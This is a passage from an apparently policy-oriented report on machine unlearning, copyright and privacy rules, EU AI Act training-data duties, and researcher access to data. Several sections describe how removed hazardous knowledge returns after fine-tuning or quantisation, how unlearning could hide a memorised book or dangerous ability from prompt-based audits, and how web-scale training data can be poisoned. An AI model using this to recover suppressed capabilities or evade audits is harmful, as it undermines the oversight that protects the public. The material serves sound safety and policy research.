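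The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If k documents are spread at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards, one request affects one shard, or 5% of the data. Twenty requests that arrive together affect about 13 shards, and 100 affect nearly all 20. Deleting one famous novel also affects nearly all the shards, because passages from it appear all over the web. Since models mostly memorise texts that appear repeatedly, sharding is least effective for the works most likely to cause a lawsuit.

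This approach also works poorly for language models, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the data, and the combination would probably be much weaker than one model trained on everything. The developer would have to accept this weakness before knowing whether anyone would ask for a deletion.

### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the finished model. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training for a "forget set", the texts the developer wants to remove, so that each adjustment makes the correct next token less probable. If the model gives the correct next token of a memorised poem a probability of 95%, repeated adjustments might lower it to 40%, then 2%, then almost zero.

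The method has no natural stopping point, because lowering the poem's probability from one in a million to one in a billion still counts as progress, even though the poem was already unlikely to appear. The same weights also produce grammar and facts, so continued training can soon make the model write nonsense. Developers usually limit the damage by training the model at the same time on a "retain set" of ordinary text that it should still handle well.

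Zhang and colleagues proposed a gentler method in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). It minimises this loss:

L = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (πθ(y|x) / πref(y|x))^β)]

- x is a prompt, and y is the continuation that the model should forget.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability of y given x in the model being changed, whose weights are θ.
- πref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
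- β is a positive number that controls how soon the adjustments weaken, often 0.1.
- E is the average over the forget set, and log is the natural logarithm.

The two models are identical at the start, so the ratio of their probabilities, r, is 1. As the model forgets, r falls towards zero and so does the loss, which cannot go below zero. Each adjustment is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent, so the two methods' adjustments are equally strong at the start.

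Suppose y is a 50-token passage and the probability of every token falls from 90% to 36%. The ratio for the whole passage is then 0.4 to the 50th power, or about 1 in 80 billion billion. With β at 0.1, the adjustments have about 2% of their original strength, while those made by gradient ascent would still be at full strength.

This makes the method more stable, but its loss measures only the probability of particular continuations after particular prompts. A model may score very well on this loss and still produce the passage after a different opening, in translation or in answer to a question.

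Providers can also leave the weights unchanged and use a filter to block the output, as OpenAI did with people's names. The table compares the options for a large language model.

| Method | Cost | Damage to other abilities | Guarantee of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole training cost again | Little, apart from the loss of useful data | Strong, if the developer finds every copy |
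| Sharded training | About 1/S of the data for one isolated deletion | Probably large, and present from the start | Strong, if the developer retrains every affected shard |
| Gradient ascent | A small fraction of the training cost | Severe if it continues too long | None |
| Negative preference optimisation | A small fraction of the training cost | Usually less than with gradient ascent | None |
| Output filter | A little extra computing for every reply | None in the weights, but some wrongly blocked replies | None, because the weights stay the same |

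### Tests of whether the knowledge returns

The early benchmarks checked whether a model that had undergone unlearning behaved like one never trained on the data. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to remove the information about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors were fictitious, the researchers could train a comparison model without any information about the removed ones. None of the methods they tested came close to matching it. Zhang and colleagues later reported reasonable results on the same benchmark even when removing half the data.

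*MUSE* (2024), by Shi and colleagues, tested eight deletion methods on news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. Most of the methods reduced copying, but they often harmed the model's general abilities and worked poorly for large deletions or a series of requests. Only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. Lowering a text's probability too far can itself cause a leak, because an attacker may notice that the model gives that text an unusually low probability.

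Later work has focused on whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a collection of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the test answers, so any recovered answer had to come from information still in the weights. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on information learned in their main training. Deeb and Roger also warn that benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

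Users can unintentionally restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. People often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it fits on a home computer. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models that had kept their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits each. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's abilities change the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel those changes.

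Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought back memorised passages from books, although they tested providers' ordinary safeguards rather than unlearning.

Unlearning is more durable when the unlearned model's behaviour is then copied into fresh weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability, partly randomised the weights and trained the resulting model to imitate the unlearned one. This model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining needed. The experiments used small models, and the same proportion for a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would still cost tens of millions of dollars, so the method is hardly practical for individual requests.

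### Removal and suppression

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that policymakers confuse removing the influence of particular data from a model's weights with stopping the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one does not achieve the other. A filter can keep a memorised phone number from users while the weights still contain it. Conversely, if a developer deletes every article about a politician's illness and retrains the model, the model may still infer the illness from reports of cancelled speeches and hospital visits.

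Whether the law requires removal or only suppression depends on the rule and on who interprets it. If the EDPB is right that weights can contain personal data, the right to erasure seems to require removal. Under Hamburg's thesis, suppression would be enough. Search engines offer a precedent for a compromise. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, while the newspaper's page stayed online. This precedent helps providers less if the model itself stores the information.

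Copyright courts divide in much the same way. The Munich rulings require removal because they treat memorised works in the weights as copies. Alsup counted suppression in Anthropic's favour, and it would also help providers under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt. A provider that serves both Germany and the United States would have to remove the works from its model or run a different model in each country.

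Suppressing the disputed material in a hosted model's outputs seems a reasonable answer to an ordinary complaint, provided it works across different wordings and the provider maintains it, because the harm to the person comes mostly from what other people read. This reasoning fails once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, since anyone who has the weights can then remove the protection.

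No known ruling has ordered a developer to use unlearning. Italy's 2023 order required correction or erasure without naming a technique, and the FTC orders required destruction. The Munich injunctions come closest, since OpenAI and Suno could comply by removing the works from the weights. They could also comply by withdrawing the models or buying licences.

No large provider has publicly documented using unlearning to comply with a legal demand. The nearest example is OpenAI's statement to the Garante about correcting errors by fine-tuning, which describes a general practice and gives no test results. Providers may have done more in private. But unlearned knowledge can return after a little fine-tuning, which would give engineers good reason to prefer a filter or to wait for the next model.

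### Removing hazardous knowledge

Safety researchers have tried the same techniques on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security topics, along with an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal calculations when it processes hazardous text. The method reduced the accuracy of the open-weight model Zephyr 7B on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point.

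In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning was meant to remove. Unlearning may still be useful as one of several safeguards on a hosted model, because users can't alter the weights unless the provider sells fine-tuning. It gives an open-weight model little protection against anyone who knows how to fine-tune.

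Filtering the training data gives better protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents that could help with biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than models with earlier safeguards. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a filtered model with web search needs other protection.

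Filtering the training data would work for copyright and privacy too, even if it misses some copies. If a passage appears 1,000 times in the raw data and the filter removes 99% of the copies, ten remain. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, a model with 8 billion parameters needed about 16 exposures to memorize a passage, though a larger model might need fewer.

A developer cannot filter out a person's data before training if that person objects only afterwards. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can exercise their rights first, but few people will know that their data is in the dataset.

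Removing text for copyright reasons and removing it for safety require different filters. Copyright protects a textbook's sentences, so a developer could delete the textbook and keep ten other sources of the same chemistry. A safety team would want to delete the dangerous parts of all eleven. A developer that drops books for legal reasons therefore can't assume its model has become safer, and losing good textbooks may make the model less capable of defensive research.

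Destroying a model can also hinder safety work. If a regulator orders a company to erase a model that has given dangerous advice, investigators lose the chance to find out why. The regulator could avoid this by allowing a sealed copy for research, but the copy would still contain the data that the company had to delete.

### Proving a deletion

An auditor who prompts a model and never sees the deleted text has only limited evidence that the text is gone. If n independent tries all fail to produce it, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of producing it on any one try is below about 3/n. After 10,000 failures, that chance could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 300 copies per million uses of the same prompt. This bound applies only to the prompts and settings the auditor tried. The EDPB similarly notes that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to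 those attacks.

Access to the weights helps an auditor a great deal. The auditor can calculate the probability of each passage directly, and can round the weights or fine-tune the model on related text to see whether the knowledge returns. If a test relied on prompts alone, a developer could use unlearning to hide a memorised book or a dangerous ability from it. The best comparison would be a model trained without the data, but producing one requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

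A model's weights cannot prove how it was trained. Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training on different datasets can produce the same weights. A developer could therefore present a plausible training record that omits the disputed data, even if the model was trained on it. They conclude that an auditor has to verify the unlearning process, because inspecting the finished model isn't enough.

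To verify the deletion process, an auditor needs records of the training data, the code and each step of the calculation. These records may contain the books or personal details that the developer promised to delete. The developer could keep only hashes of the files, but a hash of one edition of a novel won't match another edition or a quotation on a fan site.

The GDPR places the burden of proof on the developer. The EDPB thinks an authority can find that a developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance if the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that measures to make a model anonymous were effective. A developer that has removed someone's data could still lose the case because it kept too little evidence.

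## What EU law requires of model providers

EU law now requires some of the records a developer would need to prove what it trained on. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places four basic duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. Two of these duties concern copyright, and both apply whether the company hosts the model or publishes its weights.

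### Article 53 and its open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the four duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and to national authorities;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
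- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties, but not the two copyright duties, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

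A small open-weight developer therefore does not have to document its safety tests for the AI Office, but it must still publish a description of its training data. This makes sense because anyone who downloads the weights can test the model but cannot extract a list of its training sources from them.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Meta's Llama licences, for example, prohibit certain uses and require very large companies to ask for permission, so they are not free and open-source in the Act's sense.

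The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Code's five copyright measures

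Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out five copyright measures for companies that sign.

Measure 1.1 is the policy itself. A signatory must write it down in a single document, keep it up to date and put named parts of the organisation in charge of it. The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this a missed opportunity, because earlier drafts had included a commitment to public disclosure. (COMMUNIA is an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights.)

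Measure 1.2 bars signatories from bypassing paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. Their crawlers must also skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Suno's method of taking songs from YouTube would have broken this measure. The measure only covers crawling by signatories or on their behalf, and the drafters dropped a proposed duty to check datasets compiled by others. A company that downloads a collection like Books3 still risks a copyright claim, but the Code doesn't require it to investigate the collection first.

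Under measure 1.3, signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a text file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. A newspaper can use it to block one company's AI crawler while still allowing search engines, but only if it knows the crawler's name. Signatories must therefore publish information about their crawlers. The file works badly for music, because a songwriter doesn't control the robots.txt of every site that carries the song. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as labels inside a media file, once a standards body has adopted them or the industry has broadly agreed on them.

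Courts may expect model providers to honour opt-outs that are not in robots.txt. Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) reports that a Danish court accepted an opt-out written on an ordinary web page and linked from the site's footer, with no entry in robots.txt. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss it. The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which other protocols signatories should follow.

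Measure 1.4 requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. This is the hardest measure for developers of open-weight models to meet. A hosted provider can use an output filter, but a developer that publishes weights has to rely on refusal training or on removing duplicates and risky works from the training data.

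The same measure requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, which for downloadable weights means the licence. A free and open-source licence cannot restrict what people use the model for, so developers who choose one need only warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are illegal. Such a warning takes little effort to write and will deter very few people who intend to copy a book.

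Measure 1.4 changed several times during drafting. According to COMMUNIA, the first draft would have effectively required output filters, the second dealt with similar outputs at the model level, and the third dealt with memorisation. The chair then reconsidered the third version because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. Four months after the Code appeared, the Munich court gave the term legal consequences in *GEMA v OpenAI*. A measure on memorisation would have given signatories a reason to measure how much text their models had stored, and perhaps to reduce it. The final wording lets a provider that hosts its model comply by using an effective output filter, even if the model has memorised a novel.

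Measure 1.5 requires each signatory to provide a contact point and a way for rights holders to complain that it has broken its commitments. The signatory must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. If a songwriter shows that a chatbot recites a song, the provider of a hosted model can add the song to its filter, but the developer of an open-weight model can correct only the next version.

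### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The others are Pleias, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

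xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign at all in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but also complained about departures from EU copyright law. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

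Companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties. xAI and Meta have to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply, without a checklist it has already approved.

Several signatories publish weights, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Pleias, so the output measure has not stopped open-weight developers from signing. Pleias can comply most easily because it trains on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. The measure is harder to meet for a developer that trains a large open-weight model on most of the web, but that developer could argue that refusal training is enough to satisfy the "appropriate and proportionate" standard.

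### Following the rules is no defence to a copyright claim

Suno argued before a Munich court that complying with the AI Act justified its copying. The court rejected this, Conventus Law reports. Article 53 refers to copyright law without changing what that law covers, and the public summary is meant to help rights holders enforce their rights, not to replace a licence. The judges thought Suno's reading would turn a transparency duty into an immunity. They also cited the Code's statement that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

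Courts decide whether a provider that follows the Code has infringed copyright, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act either. For example, a signatory's crawler might obey every robots.txt file but collect a song's lyrics from 500 fan sites that have no such file. If the model memorises the lyrics, the company may have met every commitment in the Code and still infringe copyright under the Munich rulings.

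Signing the Code may still help in court, because a filter installed under measure 1.4 could count as evidence in the provider's favour under Szpunar's test in *Like Company v Google*. But the Code doesn't require signatories to measure the filter's error rate or publish test results.

### What the training-data summary must contain

Providers must write the public summary on a mandatory form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. It covers every stage of training, from the first pass over raw text to later fine-tuning. The main fields are:

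| Subject | What the provider discloses | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of content | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of and links to the large ones | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for what types of content | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known | The names of the rest |
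| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, behaviour and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains and all individual works |
| User data | Whether it trained on prompts or data from its other services, and which services | Anything about individual users |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | The data itself |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed it | Details of the filters |

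Readers learn very little from the size ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top range has no upper limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which would fall in the same range as a dataset ten times as large.

The definition of a large dataset matters more for safety. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content, so a provider will never have to name more than 33 for text. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, a thousandth of that amount, 300 million tokens about biological threats, was enough for a serious attempt to retrain a filtered model. The provider would have to describe the smaller datasets in general terms,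 but a description such as "scientific articles" could cover the dangerous ones.

Outsiders would learn much more from the domain list. A company that scraped 10 million domains would have to list a million of them. A small company would only have to list 1,000 or the top 5%, whichever is lower. A biosecurity researcher could check the list for sites that publish laboratory protocols, and a newspaper could check it for its own site. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a domain that isn't on the list.

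The Commission gave up much of the detail in the form to protect trade secrets. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it criticizes the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead.

### What the published summaries reveal

AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, looked for providers' public summaries as enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes 39, of which the group graded 38. Most earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The grades depend on how AIAL reads the Act and the explanatory notice, and the AI Office may read them differently. But some omissions are plain; for example, no provider listed the domains it had scraped.

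| Provider | What AIAL found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on a general help page, away from the model documentation; one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | One document for a broad family of models, despite differences in their training |
| Anthropic | Separate summaries for related models, but vague wording about when it collected data |
| Mistral | Separate summaries for related models, but no crawler names |
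| Microsoft | A statement that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content |
| xAI | Nothing about removing child sexual abuse material |
| MiniMax | The only summary AIAL found from a Chinese provider |

The lack of a summary for Sol may be lawful. AIAL acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol is based on Luna and its training doesn't differ much from Luna's.

A well-completed form is useful to outsiders interested in safety. The company must state whether it trains on its users' conversations and name the models whose outputs it used for training. If one of those models turns out to have a fault, outsiders then know that the company's model could have picked it up. Researchers who measure memorisation need comparison texts that the model cannot have seen, so they benefit from knowing the date the company last collected data. Anthropic's summary states only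 that "some data" runs up to a certain month, which is much less useful for this.

Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which version. If they did, anyone could search that version for a particular book or a paper on growing a pathogen, though they still wouldn't know whether the provider had filtered that text out before training.

The form's largest gap for safety is that it covers only *illegal* content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. It does not cover lawful material such as a virology textbook, so a developer need not disclose whether it removed documents useful for making biological weapons. The form also excludes data selection meant to change the model's capabilities. Outsiders therefore can't use it to find out whether a company has filtered dangerous knowledge from its training data, one of the most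 promising safeguards for open-weight models.

More detailed fields in the disclosure form would not fully solve the problem of accountability. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure rules do little for accountability while the practices and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The criticism is fair, since the form records what a company collected but not why it kept one document and deleted another. Still, a list of scraped domains, which the law already requires, would be a real improvement on what companies publish now.

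Companies have a reason to be vague about their training data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that disclosures in Europe may expose providers to lawsuits elsewhere. For example, if a company lists a pirate library in its European summary, American authors whose books were in that library could use the summary as evidence against the company.

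### What the AI Office has done so far

Many companies ignored the summary duty while nobody could enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that three signatories of the Code released new models without the required summary. Before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summary on the Commission's form from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three had published something when AIAL counted in August 2026. The threat of fines most likely explains the change, since the duty itself was already a year old.

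The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the form or had not answered its earlier informal questions.

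In the same week, the Commission sent separate safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protect their weights from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. By November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

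The AI Office could learn far more about safety from these answers than from any training-data summary. But it requested them under the Act's safety rules, so copyright law did little to help obtain them. At most, the copyright requests have put the Office in contact with smaller providers that did not receive the safety questions.

The Office has not announced any fine under these rules. An open letter that Uuk describes urged EU leaders to make sure the Office follows its information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. Staffing may limit how fast the Office can do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The copyright duties are among the easiest to enforce, though, because checking whether a form has a domain list takes only minutes.

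The AI Office can fine a provider for leaving out the domain list, but it won't check individual works, so a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book has to go to court. According to Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, draft procedural rules would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A careful provider would keep its training records for at least ten years, which would also help anyone investigating an old model's behaviour.

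Regulators may not learn everything they need from records. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to providers.

### The Digital Omnibus and plans for copyright reform

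In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The package would amend the AI Act and the GDPR through separate proposals.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act but left Article 53 unchanged. It postponed the logging duties and other rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the legislators set fixed dates. They also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

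The GDPR changes were not part of that regulation. The Commission's proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. It would also make it easier to argue that a company holds no personal data if it has no realistic means of identifying anyone, even if someone else could.

A third change would affect the choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights. The proposal would allow developers to process leftover sensitive data, such as health details, that they had tried to keep out of a model. If they found such data in the model, they would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A provider that hosts its model could do this with a filter. A developer that published the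 weights could hardly use this option, because it would be handing the data to third parties.

Copyright reform is less advanced. The 2019 directive that created the text and data mining exception provides for a review no earlier than June 2026. Members of the European Parliament have called for stronger transparency and payment for creators, including a rebuttable presumption that a provider used a work. This would shift the burden of proof from the creator to the provider. To prove that a novel wasn't in its training data, a provider would need a searchable record of everything it trained on. Safety auditors would also benefit from that record if they had access to it.

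*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the present opt-out against both this presumption and a general licensing duty. Biga argues that even if the law placed no limits on training, copyright would still protect creators when a model produces an output. This argument is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight models, which Meta is known for, because only the provider of a hosted model can control its outputs.

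### Which duties favour hosted models

A provider's duties before training, such as making sure its crawler respects paywalls, are the same whatever it later does with the model's weights. That choice affects only the duties that apply after training.

| Duty or power | Which architecture it favours | Information it gives overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Neither | Little for the public; the AI Office can ask for it |
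| Lawful crawling and opt-outs | Neither | Crawler names and behaviour |
| Safeguards against infringing outputs | Hosted | None required |
| Complaints from rights holders | Hosted, because the provider can correct the live model | Individual failures, known to the provider and the complainant |
| Public training-data summary | Neither | Sources, user data and AI-generated data |
| Technical documentation | Open-source models without systemic risk, which are exempt | Training methods and test results, for authorities only |
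| Withdrawal or recall of a model | Hosted, because existing downloads stay in use | None |

None of these duties requires a company to host its model. The output measure comes closest, but it is voluntary, and its wording takes account of what is technically possible with published weights. The Munich rulings put far more pressure on open-weight developers than anything in Article 53.

The technical documentation is the most valuable source for an overseer because it must describe how the provider tested the model and the results. Only authorities can see it, and they must keep it confidential. University researchers have only the public summary, which currently doesn't name any scraped websites.

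## What outside researchers can examine

University researchers who want to check a provider's safety claims need more than the public summary. They may need the training data, the weights, records of real conversations, or permission to test the model in ways the provider's terms forbid. Copyright and privacy law mostly make these harder to get, though in a few places they give researchers rights that companies probably wouldn't offer.

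### From a list of sources to silence

Meta's paper introducing the first LLaMA models, published by Touvron and colleagues in February 2023, listed seven sources of training data and the share that came from each. Books made up 4.5%, and the paper stated that some of them came from Books3. In July, Richard Kadrey and two other authors sued Meta and cited this passage. They did not need to extract any text from the model to argue that Meta had copied their books.

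Meta released Llama 2 eleven days later. The Llama 2 paper describes the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released that March, had withheld the model's size, hardware and training method as well as its data.

Secrecy about training data makes safety test results hard to interpret. If a model gives safe answers to a published set of test questions, outsiders can't tell whether it had seen those questions in training, so they don't know whether it would answer new ones as safely.

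The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | What companies had already published |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies' own reports, which could include new disclosures |
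| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | Companies' reports, or the Index team's own search for six companies |

Scores fell in 2025 partly because the measure changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared.

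### Reasons for the secrecy

Companies have reasons to withhold details about their training data besides the obvious one, copyright lawsuits. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. He did not reply when the reporter asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the training data.

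Some evidence supports the security argument. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web domains that a public image dataset still linked to and put new content there. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in some large datasets for $60. A company that publishes its list of domains makes this attack easier if it plans to crawl the same sites again.

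Companies may withhold details of their training data to avoid lawsuits or to keep an advantage over competitors. Wan and colleagues found that companies were also among the least open about training compute, the computing power used to build a model. Disclosing compute gives copyright holders no grounds to sue, so competition probably explains part of the secrecy. Meta's release of Llama 2 suggests that lawsuits matter too. Meta published the weights, the architecture and the processor time but withheld the sources of the data, which is odd if it mainly feared competitors. The data mix could still have been worth protecting from them, though, since the weights don't reveal it.

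Internal documents are better evidence than such inferences. In messages that became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, a Meta product manager listed ways to reduce the risk of training on the pirate library Library Genesis, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote in 2025 that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on training data. It didn't identify them, so this is weaker evidence.

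But the law doesn't force companies to stay silent. IBM and xAI are subject to the same American copyright law, yet IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Index and xAI scored 14. Fear of lawsuits probably explains why several companies hide which books they trained on, but it explains much less of the secrecy about computing power or how people use the models.

### Datasets that went offline

Rights holders have also had data taken down that researchers could previously download. In August 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, got the website hosting Books3 to remove it. Books3 was part of the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI assembled and used to train its Pythia models. EleutherAI built Pythia so that people could compare a model with its exact training data, but researchers who don't already have a copy can no longer download all of that data from its original host.

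Test questions can become unavailable in the same way. MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems widely used to test models. In January 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, disabled its copy after the education company Art of Problem Solving sent it a takedown notice.

In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners responded to the legal risk by publishing the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Researchers can share this data with little legal risk, but they can't use it to find out what a commercial model learned from novels that aren't in the dataset.

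Outsiders can also check public datasets for problems that the publisher missed, which they can't do with a company's private data. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned images. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled it, took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

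### The LAION case and the limits of research exceptions

The leading European case on copying for AI research also concerns LAION-5B. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in 2024, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

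The appeal judges held that two exceptions covered the copy. The general text and data mining exception applied even though the agency's terms banned automated downloading, because the ban was in ordinary language and nobody had shown that software could have recognised it as an opt-out in 2021. The exception for research organisations also applied, although companies later trained commercial image generators on the dataset. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

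The research exception gives a university more freedom than the general exception does. Rights holders cannot opt out of it, contracts cannot override it, and the university may store its copies securely to verify results later. But it does not generally allow the university to share those copies. German law lets researchers share them with a limited group working on the same project, or with individuals who check the quality of the research, and only until that work ends. LAION avoided this problem by publishing links instead of copies, but links stop working, so another team may not be able to rebuild the same dataset.

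In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons asked the European Commission to clarify that researchers may share such datasets with the public, so that others can reproduce their results. Publishers could fairly object that a public dataset of complete novels would make their books freely available, as Books3 did. Giving other research groups secure access would meet most of the scientific need with less risk to sales.

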